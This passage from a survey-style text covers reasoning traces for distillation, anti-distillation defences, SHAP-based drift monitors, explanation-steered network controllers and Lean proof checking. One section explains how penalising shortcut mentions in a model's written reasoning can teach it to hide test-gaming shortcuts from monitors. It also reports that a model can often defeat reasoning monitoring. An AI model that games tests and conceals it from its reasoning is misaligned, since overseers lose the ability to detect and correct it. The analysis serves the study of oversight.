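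The program's traces are short and uniform, unlike a reasoning model's, so in a second experiment Bhambri and colleagues compared them with three kinds of trace based on DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. The first was R1's raw trace, for questions that R1 had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other two, which were a summary of that trace in under 100 words and an after-the-fact explanation.

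They trained four students on each kind of trace, using only CoTemp QA. Raw R1 traces produced the most accurate student in every case except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces produced the least accurate students.

The researchers then showed the traces to 100 people, 25 for each kind. Each person read five questions with answers and traces, and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Raw R1 | Summary | Later explanation | Program's correct trace |
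|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped to understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

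Raw R1 traces came last on every measure. The program's traces did best on most, although people found they took more effort than the summaries. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that the differences between raw R1 traces and the program's traces were statistically significant for all the qualities tested.

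One example shows what people disliked. The question is which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The program's trace quotes one fact, that he was general secretary of his party from 2018 to 2022. The R1-style trace goes through his other positions, discusses whether party membership counts as a position, concludes that "which position" calls for a single answer, and dismisses two entries as probable data errors.

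This detour may be the useful part for a student, because it shows how to reject a wrong candidate. But the experiment does not identify which feature of the R1 traces helped. They are longer than the program's traces, come from a far more capable model and contain more of the reasoning, and any of these differences could explain the better results.

The ratings also don't show whether readers could catch a wrong answer. Nobody tested this, and in several earlier experiments people's ratings of an explanation did not match what they did with it. The consistency question covers only whether the trace fits the passage, and readers cannot tell from the text whether the trace is faithful.

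Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design training traces separately from explanations for people. According to the shorter paper, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models already do something similar by writing a trace for their own use and a summary for the person.

### The value of a trace to a particular student

If readability is a poor guide to a trace's value for training, developers need another measure. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, define one by comparing two training runs:

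value = M(student trained on traces and answers) − M(student trained on the answers alone)

M is the student's score on a chosen test. Both runs start from the same student and use the same questions, answers and schedule, so only the traces differ. The value depends on the student and the test as well as the traces, and it can be negative. For example, in the experiment with correct traces, training on them raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by about 23 points on MARCO and lowered it by about 7 on CoTemp QA.

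Computing this value for every possible set of traces would take far too much training. Li and colleagues' method, REDIST, uses the student's immediate response to a trace as a cheaper guide:

1. The student attempts each question four times. The method keeps one attempt, preferring those with the right answer.
2. A larger model rewrites that attempt in up to four ways. If the answer was right, it removes unsupported claims and makes the links between facts explicit. If the answer was wrong, it also receives the right answer and repairs the reasoning.
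3. A frozen copy of the student, whose weights do not change, reads the question, the evidence and each candidate trace, and then answers.
4. Among the candidates that lead the copy to the right answer, the method selects the one that makes it most confident in that answer.

In symbols, the selected trace is

R* = the R that maximises q(Y | Q, E, R)

where q is the probability that the frozen student gives to the right answer Y after reading the question Q, the evidence E and the trace R. If no candidate passes, the method falls back on the student's own attempt if its answer was right, and otherwise on the answer alone.

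The method also adjusts the training so that a long trace does not drown out a short answer:

loss = (1 − α) × (average over all tokens) + α × (average over answer tokens)

With α = 0.15, the five answer tokens in the earlier example make up about 17% of the loss instead of 2.5%.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require the reader to combine facts from several passages. They then tested it on MuSiQue and on three sets of questions that it had not trained on:

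| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Student's own traces, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

Relative to training on answers, REDIST added 2.2 points on MuSiQue and 20.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The unedited traces cost 13.6 points on MuSiQue but added 4.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. (These differences only approximate the value in the formula, because the training runs also differed in their examples and in how heavily they weighted the answers.)

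In the earlier experiment, Bhambri and colleagues tested each student only on the kind of question it had trained on, where training on answers alone is hard to beat. On other kinds of questions, correct traces might have helped and wrong traces might have done harm, but the experiment could not have detected either effect.

When the larger model wrote traces without seeing the student's own attempt, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 48.3%, though on MuSiQue it fell only to 55.4%. Li and colleagues take this as support for starting from the student's reasoning, even when the rewriter changes much of it.

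REDIST beat training on answers alone and training on unedited traces for all four student models on both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its lead over rival methods was less consistent. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% with REDIST and 57.9% with the closest rival, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 test questions. For Qwen3-4B, a simpler method of selecting traces did slightly better than REDIST on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

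The selection step resembles the simulatability test and has the same weakness. The frozen student receives the question and the evidence, so it may find the answer without the trace. A trace can also pass by stating the answer, which the rewriter has whenever it repairs a failed attempt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not prove that the steps are correct or that the student will learn from them. In one comparison, a rewriter with a slightly higher rate of successful repairs produced a student that scored 6 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

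People might prefer these traces to R1's, because the rewriter has instructions to cut irrelevant material and name each link, which is close to what the human readers preferred. But nobody has asked people to read them, and the final choice among candidates depends only on the student.

### Reasoning in a familiar style

A trace doesn't have to come from the model that produced the answer. To train a student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) kept a strong teacher's answers and had another model generate the reasoning. Using 10,000 conversations with a larger Qwen model, Wang trained a generator to write Qwen-style reasoning that leads to a given answer. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and Wang then trained the two against each other. For each example, the critic picked the most convincing of four traces.

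Wang compared the invented traces with the reasoning recorded in a public collection of coding sessions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both training sets had the same 5,000 prompts and Fable 5 answers. The student trained on the invented traces solved 68.3% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming test, while the student trained on the recorded ones solved 64.6%. On another programming test, MBPP+, the scores were 59.5% and 52.4%.

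Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style. This fits REDIST's reliance on the student's own attempts, but the evidence is thin. The HumanEval+ gap is six problems out of 164, and Wang trained each student only once. The student trained on the recorded traces scored 66.5% at one point in training and 33.5% later, before recovering, so the final gap depends partly on when training stopped.

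Wang describes the collection's reasoning as Fable 5's real trace, but also notes that providers of the strongest models return at most a short summary. If that reasoning is a summary, the experiment compared a summary with a full trace, and style may have had little to do with the result.

A bad trace can do far more harm than these gaps suggest. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the student scored 59.2% on HumanEval+ when trained on Wang's traces and 3.7% when trained on traces invented by an earlier method. Wang describes the earlier traces as generic in tone and prone to restating the answer instead of deriving it. Real Qwen reasoning with Qwen's own answers produced only 47.0%, so a familiar style is not enough when the answers come from a weaker teacher.

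The invented traces cannot faithfully describe how Fable 5 reached its answers, because they were written without access to its reasoning. Wang's judge rated how much they resembled real Qwen traces, not whether their steps were correct. They may be useful for training a student model, but they would mislead a person who took them as Fable 5's reasons.

### Readers the developer does not want

A company that sells access to a model may not want anyone to train on the model's reasoning. Competitors could copy abilities that were expensive to build, and dangerous abilities could spread more quickly. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading providers hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with summaries.

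Summaries do not stop distillation. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on output from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and the smaller model learned less from summaries than from fuller reasoning but still gained considerable ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on the commercial models' traces. On MATH, which is harder, the traces added at most 5 points. Small models did well without traces on CoTemp QA, but the GSM8K result shows that this does not hold on every benchmark.

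Another defence is to leave the reasoning visible but make it a worse lesson. Allouah and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Antidistillation sampling, by Savani and colleagues, steers the teacher away from words that would be most useful to a stand-in student. Allouah and colleagues' own method, product of experts, mixes the teacher's prediction for each next token with that of a small model:

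p(token) ∝ p_teacher(token)^(1 − γ) × p_small(token)^γ

If the teacher gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, and the small model gives them the reverse, then setting γ = 0.65 lowers the teacher's more likely token to about 40%. The method therefore suppresses any of the teacher's knowledge that the small model lacks.

Earlier tests of such defences assumed a student that learns equally from every trace. A determined copier could instead give each trace a weight proportional to exp(η × v), where v estimates how much that trace would improve the student and η sets how picky it is. On GSM8K, the difference was large:

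| Teacher's output | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.2% | About 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

The defences lowered the picky student's accuracy by only 5 to 7 points. They also lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 to 6 points, from about 13 wrong answers in 100 to 18, so paying users lost almost as much as the copier did. These figures may overstate the defences' effect, because this student only reweighted the traces it already had and could also have asked the teacher new questions.

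The defences had very different effects on people who want to check the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify each step, see its relevance and check it. Its grades agreed well with human ratings of 30 traces. Product of experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling and stayed closer to the undefended teacher.

In one example, a plane has 12 rows of eight seats, passengers may use only three-quarters of the seats, and the problem is to find how many stay empty. The undefended teacher reaches 24 and then checks the answer several times. With product of experts, it gives a tidy four-step solution. With antidistillation sampling, it repeats the question and the word "raid" without solving the problem. The judge was instructed to ignore length and style, so the scores do not reflect how much easier a person might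 find the four-step solution.

A defence against distillation can look almost perfect on accuracy while removing the reasoning that users need to check an answer. Ma and colleagues rewrote the teacher's traces after they were produced, and reported that the student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to two, leaving users with only an answer.

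Summaries take less effort to read, and the ratings of R1's traces suggest that most readers would prefer them. But a reader who has only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out or adds. In the Collard example, the summary-style trace omits the two entries dismissed as probable errors in the longer trace. It also includes a claim that is not in the longer trace, that he joined another party after his time in the European Parliament. Radiologists who did better with step-by-step reasoning than without AI would also have less to work with if a provider shortened that reasoning.

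### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also use traces to watch for misbehaviour. If they penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, they can make the traces less useful for this purpose.

Suppose a model writes "I will just return the value the test expects" and then does so. It can avoid a penalty on that sentence by solving the problem properly or by leaving the sentence out. Both avoid the penalty equally well, and the second is usually easier.

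In a hypothetical case, the model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks before the penalty and mentions 80 of them. After the penalty, it takes 90 and mentions 20. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by 75%, although they had fallen by only 10% and the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 20 to 70.

Google has a policy meant to prevent this. To keep Argon's reasoning useful for monitoring, Google avoids training directly against the programs that monitor it or using their output as a training signal, according to the company's safety report for the model, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

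## Software that acts on explanation scores

A program must be able to interpret some language to search a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Ordinary software can't, but it can act on numerical explanations. It needs fixed field names, consistent units, values that arrive before it has to act, and a rule for handling each value.

If one of these changes, people may not notice. Changing the baseline, for instance, moved our refused applicant's utilisation figure from −120 to −240. A clerk who saw the figure double overnight would ask why, but a program that sends every file with a value below −200 to a fraud team would just start sending more files.

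### An alarm for changing attributions

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so it cannot quickly check whether its model still predicts well. It can calculate attributions at once. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a monitor in Amazon's SageMaker Clarify that uses them:

1. Calculate a global SHAP value for each input on the training data, which combines its attributions across many predictions.
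2. Do the same on live data at regular intervals.
3. Rank the inputs by their live values, and score that ranking against the one from training.
4. Raise an alert if the score is below 0.90.

The score is called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the i-th input in the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the i-th input in the live ranking, and a is an input's attribution in training. The score is 1 when the ranking is unchanged.

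Suppose that in the lender's training data, applicants typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points of utilisation, 0.75 missed payments and 5 thousand of income. Under the scoring rule, these differences are worth 60, 30 and 10 points, or shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lender then advertises to a wider public, and incomes now typically differ from the average by 35 thousand, which is worth 70 points. The live order becomes income, utilisation, missed payments:

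- Live ranking: 0.1/1 + 0.6/1.585 + 0.3/2 = 0.629
- Training ranking: 0.6/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.1/2 = 0.839
- NDCG: 0.629 / 0.839 = 0.749

The monitor raises an alert, although the rule has not changed and every score is correct. A software fault that recorded many monthly incomes as annual ones could produce the same ranking and the same 0.749. The lender should carry on in the first case but stop lending in the second. The alert shows only that the order of importance has changed, not why it changed or whether the predictions have become less accurate.

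The formula also ignores the size of the live attributions. AWS designed it to react most when an input that mattered a lot in training falls down the ranking, so its sensitivity depends on the training shares:

| Training shares (utilisation, missed payments, income) | Live order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Utilisation, income, missed payments | 0.97 | No |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Missed payments, utilisation, income | 0.87 | Yes |
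| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Income, missed payments, utilisation | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | Income, missed payments, utilisation | 0.97 | No |

In the last row the order has completely reversed, but the training shares were so close that no reordering could trigger the alert.

### What the alarm record contains

In the format given by AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the lender's alert would look like this:

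```
{
  "label": "approved",
  "metric_name": "shap",
  "constraint_check_type": "feature_attribution_drift_check",
  "description": "Feature attribution drift 0.749 exceeds threshold 0.9"
}
```

All four fields hold text, so a program has to extract the score from the last one. The wording there is backwards, since 0.749 is below 0.9. No field identifies the input that moved, because the monitor scores the whole ranking at once. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the monitor publishes each input's global SHAP value separately, under a name such as "feature_income". To find the cause, a program would do better to read those values.

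Software decides when to raise the alert, but the alert is meant for a person, who decides what to do about it. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, by Tan, Donini, Kenthapadi and colleagues, describes the alert's purpose as letting model owners take corrective action.

AWS closed the monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises others to run the SHAP library on their own schedule, so they must also choose their own threshold. The example programs in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* show how arbitrary a default can be. They monitor inputs rather than explanation scores. One sends an alert when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted and another when more than 5% have, so if two of 20 inputs drift, only the second sends an alert.

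### False alarms and missed failures

Attributions can reveal changes that don't show up in predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) includes cases in which changes in several attributions cancel out. If a loan applicant's utilisation falls by 10 points and their income falls by 15 thousand, the first change adds 30 points to their score and the second removes 30, so only the attributions change.

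It is harder to show that such changes matter. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) argues that nobody knows when the monitors sold by Amazon and Google reliably signal a real drop in performance. It adds that attributions can be sensitive to small changes in the data. Ranking the features makes this worse when two are nearly tied. If utilisation and missed payments have almost equal live values, random variation can switch their order from day to day, and the lender's score will jump between 1 and 0.87.

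Some methods can give different explanations for the same data. LIME explains a prediction by randomly varying the input and fitting a simple model to the results. *FMMO* (2026) rejected it for monitoring because a changed explanation could come from the random variation or from real drift, with no way to tell which.

A ranking can also be too stable. *FAROS* (2026) tested SHAP on a controller for mobile networks by randomising the controller's learned parameters. The resulting rankings still had correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 with the original rankings, which suggests that they partly reflect the data rather than what the controller learned. A monitor that compares rankings might therefore miss serious damage to the model.

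Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) provide the best evidence that attributions can give early warning, in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* They used an attribution for each edge to monitor models that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. At first the monitor compared edges by name. Renaming the points, which changes nothing about a graph, shifted the monitor's drift measure by 0.69 on artificial graphs and 0.83 on real ones, on a scale where 1 means that the model has stopped relying on its most important edges. Comparing edges by their position in the structure removed the false shift. A fixed field name is therefore useful to software only if it refers to the same thing each time.

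They then tested whether the corrected monitor gave a warning before the model failed. The model counted as failing when its sets of possible answers contained the right one less often than promised, for example less than 90% of the time. With four kinds of gradual change, the warning came 8 to 14.5 steps before the failure, and a harmless change caused no alarms in 30 runs.

The warning depends on the model having a fallback. Suppose the model can recognise a case from either of two patterns. When one fades, it relies more on the other, so its attributions change while its answers are still right. For models without a good fallback, the main measure typically reacted 3.5 steps after the failure. It also missed all 30 runs in which the harm came from denser background connections, which the attributions did not track. A second measure, of how importance was spread across the graph, detected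 that change.

### EXPLORA: changing a controller's decisions

Parts of a mobile network must adjust several times a second, too fast for anyone to read an alert. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) lets software use explanations to change a controller's decisions directly.

Their controller is a neural network that divides a base station's capacity among three types of traffic: broadband, sensors and other machines, and messages that must arrive quickly. For each type, it chooses how many of 50 blocks of radio capacity to reserve and which of three scheduling rules to use. It was trained by trial and error with a numerical reward, and its input is a compressed version of the network's measurements, so SHAP could explain its choices only in terms of the compressed numbers. SHAP also took 26 hours on experiments with four or more users, while EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average.

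EXPLORA records the controller's behavior as a graph. Each node represents a combination of settings and stores the measurements that followed, such as the bitrate and the amount of data waiting to be sent. Links show which settings the controller chose next. For people, EXPLORA condenses the graph into a small decision tree and a table of short sentences.

The steering program uses neither of these. It receives the controller's decisions before the base station does, and works from the stored averages:

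1. It looks up the average measurements that followed the proposed settings in the past and calculates the expected reward.
2. If this is at least as high as the average reward over the last 10 or 20 decisions, it passes the settings on.
3. Otherwise, it looks at all the settings that have previously followed the current ones and finds those with the highest expected reward.
4. If these beat the proposal, it sends them instead.

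An operator can change the goal, for example to the highest bitrate. On a network emulator, steering improved the median bitrate by 4% and the tail of the distribution by 10%. Fiandrino and colleagues measured an average action-change rate of 63% with a memory of 10 decisions and 59% with a memory of 20, so the program acted more like a second controller than an occasional safeguard.

The stored averages can mislead the program. If the controller uses certain settings mainly when the signal is strong, those settings will have a high average even if they did not cause it. The program could then choose them when the signal is weak. Looking only at settings that have followed the current ones provides only a little context.

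### What followed EXPLORA

Two later systems from overlapping teams take more account of the network's state. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) translates measurements into logical terms. For example, "inc(users, Q4)" means the number of users has risen into the top quarter of its range. The program then searches for the best action the controller has taken before in a similar state. These terms also reduce the number of possible nodes for EXPLORA's controller from 31,752 to 180.

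*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast, so a term can also express that throughput is high but about to drop. The program looks up which action had the best results when the network went from its current state to the forecast one. It overrides the controller only if that action's expected reward is higher by a set margin (3% in the experiments).

| System | Task | Reported gain | Rival method on the same task |
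|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLORA | Dividing capacity | 4% in median bitrate | – |
| SymbXRL | Choosing which users to serve | 11.76% in median cumulative reward | Metis, 0.07% |
| SIA | Dividing capacity | 25.7% in cumulative reward | EXPLORA, 1.8% |
| SIA | Choosing which users to serve | 12.0% in cumulative reward | Metis, 0.1% |

SIA's large lead over EXPLORA may come more from the forecasts, which EXPLORA lacked, than from better explanations. Giving both programs the same forecasts would help settle this.

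SymbXRL can also enforce an operator's rule. Duttagupta and colleagues barred one user from the schedule for about 500 steps. Removing the user from each decision quickly lowered the reward, but choosing the best past action that excluded the user raised it.

SIA produces an explanation in 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 141 for SHAP. These controllers work on cycles from 10 milliseconds to one second long, so SHAP would be too slow for the fastest cycles but not for the slowest. SIA's records are nearly empty at first, so Jabbari and colleagues suggest filling them in advance from old data.

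SIA's published procedure also shows that small coding choices can matter when nobody reads each explanation. If the program has no record of how the proposed action performed in the current state, it sets the expected reward to zero. When rewards are positive, almost any recorded alternative will then score higher than an untried action. The program checks the forecast measurements one by one and stops at the first that offers an improvement, so its choice can depend on their order.

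### A structured record with wrong numbers

The vendor evaluation from Fettke and colleagues appears well suited to a program, because it comes as a record with named fields. Only some of them are usable:

| Field | Can another program act on it? |
|---|---|
| Total score (4.05) and threshold (5.0) | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| Scores for compliance, timeline, price and reputation | Yes, but the record omits their weights |
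| Status | Yes, if the agent always chooses from a fixed list |
| Predicted score (6.3) | Partly, because only a sentence describes the change that would produce it |
| Contributions of compliance and timeline | No, because the record gives no baseline |
| Question, justifications, summaries and required improvements | No, these are prose |

The weights are in the agent's instructions, so we can check the figures. The total is right: 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 4 = 4.05. The contributions are not. A natural baseline is a vendor that scores 5 on everything and so just reaches the threshold:

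| Criterion | Score | Weight | Contribution in the record | Contribution against a baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3 | 25% | −2.25 | −0.50 |
| Timeline | 4 | 25% | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Reputation | 4 | 20% | Not given | −0.20 |
| Price | 5 | 30% | Not given | 0 |

The calculated contributions add up to −0.95, exactly the change from 5.0 to 4.05. The record's figure for compliance would require a baseline of 12 on a scale that ends at 10. The record attributes 87% of the gap to compliance and timeline, but the correct share is 79% against the 5.0 baseline, or 55% against a perfect score.

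A language model probably wrote these figures without calculating them. The agent's settings list SHAP and causal inference among its tools, but its method appears in the record as "SHAP-style", and Fettke and colleagues say that a language model is the judge in their example. They expect more robust systems to use a dedicated scoring tool. Their aim was to show how to build explanations into a process, not to test the numbers.

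Another program could easily accept the record, because the two wrong figures agree with each other (the predicted score of 6.3 is exactly 4.05 + 2.25). The error does no harm at a threshold of 5.0, since the true figure of 5.8 also passes. At a threshold of 6.0, the vendor's software might pay for a certificate because it expects a pass, and then fail.

A better record would include the weights, the baseline and all four contributions. The receiving program could then add the contributions to the baseline and reject the record if the sum did not match the score. This check would catch bad arithmetic, but not a compliance score of 3 that should have been 7.

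### Acting on one's own explanations

A system that acts on its own explanations changes the data used to produce later ones. Suppose EXPLORA's controller tries some settings once, during a burst of interference, and they get a low average. The steering program may then replace them whenever the controller proposes them again, so no second measurement can correct the first. Fiandrino and colleagues found that the program rarely replaced the same action more than three times, which suggests this was uncommon in their 30-minute experiments. They also found that the controller tried new actions less often under steering.

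A drift monitor can have a similar problem if it triggers retraining automatically. If a fault has corrupted the income field, the new model learns from the corrupted data, and the monitor takes its new baseline from the same data. The score returns to 1 and the alarm stops. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose the cause of drift and guide the remedy. This is safer than retraining after every alarm, but it depends on the diagnosis being right.

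The feedback is most direct when the explanation is part of the reward. In *Explanation-Guided Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Joint Resource Allocation and Scheduling* (2026), a network controller's training reward is the quality of service plus an explanation term:

explanation term = 1 / H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The pᵢ are shares based on the SHAP values of the controller's inputs, and the entropy H measures how evenly they are spread. With three equally important inputs and logarithms to base 2, H is 1.58 and the term is 0.63. With shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, H falls to 0.57 and the term rises to 1.76. The controller therefore gets a higher reward for relying on a single input, even if the network serves its users no better. This could make its behaviour easier to explain, but could also teach the controller to ignore useful information. Like a penalty on written reasoning,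 the term directly rewards a change in the explanation.

One way to avoid a separate explanation is to make the controller itself readable. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces a network controller to one short formula for each type of traffic, which software can run and an engineer can read. The formulas use four quantities, including channel quality and load.

### Signals or explanations?

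*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey by Saeed and Omlin (2021), lists machine-to-machine explanation as a direction for research. One could still object that none of these outputs are explanations, since a program that compares 0.749 with 0.90 understands no more than a thermostat does. The survey defines explainability as providing insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need, and it is odd to say that such a program gains insights.

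The objection is right about understanding, but understanding depends on the recipient. The lender's SHAP values account for its scores whether a clerk or a program reads them, so they are explanations in both cases. The NDCG score is only a signal, because it measures how a set of explanations has changed and does not account for any output. EXPLORA's graph describes the controller's behaviour, but the steering program uses only the average results of past actions, which might be just as useful if they came from a different controller on the same network.

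Researchers should test whether an explanation signal works better than signals that are easier to compute. When Szandala and Raczkowski set each monitor to give no false alarms on harmless change, a measure of the graphs' structure that ignored the model gave 8 steps of warning, compared with 3 for their main attribution measure. It also caught the harmful change in background connections. On real payment data in which nothing was changing, however, the structural measures raised false alarms and the main attribution measure did not. For the network controllers, the obvious comparison is a plain table of past actions and rewards, with no explanation. The published gains are over unassisted controllers and other explanation methods, so they do not show that the explanations themselves contributed.

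## A proof checker, and the people who rely on it

A proof checker tests whether every step of an argument follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof can safely come from a source that nobody trusts. In autumn 2026, AI companies published several new mathematical proofs both as prose for mathematicians and as code for a checker called Lean.

### What Lean checks

Suppose someone wants to prove that the lender would have approved our refused applicant at any utilisation up to 50%. With utilisation as a whole number, this takes three lines of Lean:

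```
theorem approved (u : Int) (h : u ≤ 50) :
    300 + 2 * 50 - 3 * u - 40 * 2 ≥ 170 := by
  omega
```

The first line introduces the utilisation u and the assumption that it is at most 50. The second gives the conclusion, using the applicant's income of 50 thousand and two missed payments. The third calls omega, a routine that searches for proofs about whole-number arithmetic.

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks the proof that omega found. If omega has a bug and returns a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel checks a language model's proof the same way, whether the model found it by reasoning or guessed. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the tool or model that produced the proof. If someone changes the 50 in the first line to 51, no proof exists, because the applicant would score only 167.

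The kernel can't check whether the theorem describes the real lender. If the lender actually deducts 60 points for each missed payment, the theorem is still true of the formula as written but is no use to the applicant. The assumptions can also contradict each other. A theorem that assumes utilisation is both below 50 and above 80 holds for any conclusion, including that everyone gets a loan. So a person has to read the theorem's statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

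In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), a language model proposes a mathematical model and assumptions for a scientific question, a scientist approves or rejects each assumption, and Lean checks the logic. In four example tasks, the scientist read at most 97 lines (typically about 30), while Lean's kernel checked up to 428 (typically about 300). These counts measure how much reading the checker saves, but not how often a scientist would spot a wrong assumption. The scientist also has to know Lean well enough to read those lines.

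A proof can pass a checker without being informative. The single word "omega" passes Lean's check but gives a person no reason for the result. A prose proof would be: "With income and missed payments fixed, the score is 320 − 3u, which is at least 170 when u is at most 50." A reader can also work out from this what a pay rise would do.

### Correct proofs and understanding

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

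Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians discussed and simplified it until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists argue that companies now rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up that isolates the new methods and credits earlier work.

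Lean cannot resolve this objection, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. The medallists warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements could harm mathematics rather than enrich it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that an AI system's proof may take many mathematicians to interpret, as some human proofs do.

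Both sides therefore expect people to do a lot of work after the proof is finished. They disagree about whether the companies' pace will leave time for it. A Lean version can help, since a mathematician who simplifies the proof can rerun the checker after each change. The Lean version does not replace the prose version, which has to convey the idea.

### Guaranteed accuracy for a small model

Researchers can also prove things about an AI model if they can define its task precisely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose the very simple task of naming the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do this. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

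Each proof guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. The first part is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never gives a result higher than the model's true accuracy. In the second part, the researchers run the calculation on a particular model, and the result is b. Nearly all of a proof's length is in the calculation, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

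The easiest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest. The order of the list hardly matters.

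| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the model works | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| The model's division into three parts | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| The account of how it weights and copies numbers | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same account, without one refinement | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on how the three parts combine. To show that the model gets 30, 10, 50, 20 right, it is enough to check simpler lists such as 30, 30, 50, 20 and 10, 10, 50, 20. These lists contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer of them.

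The third proof treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst case for that group. This takes less work than checking every combination of three numbers, but the worst case may never happen. In general, a proof has to assume the worst about anything its explanation leaves out.

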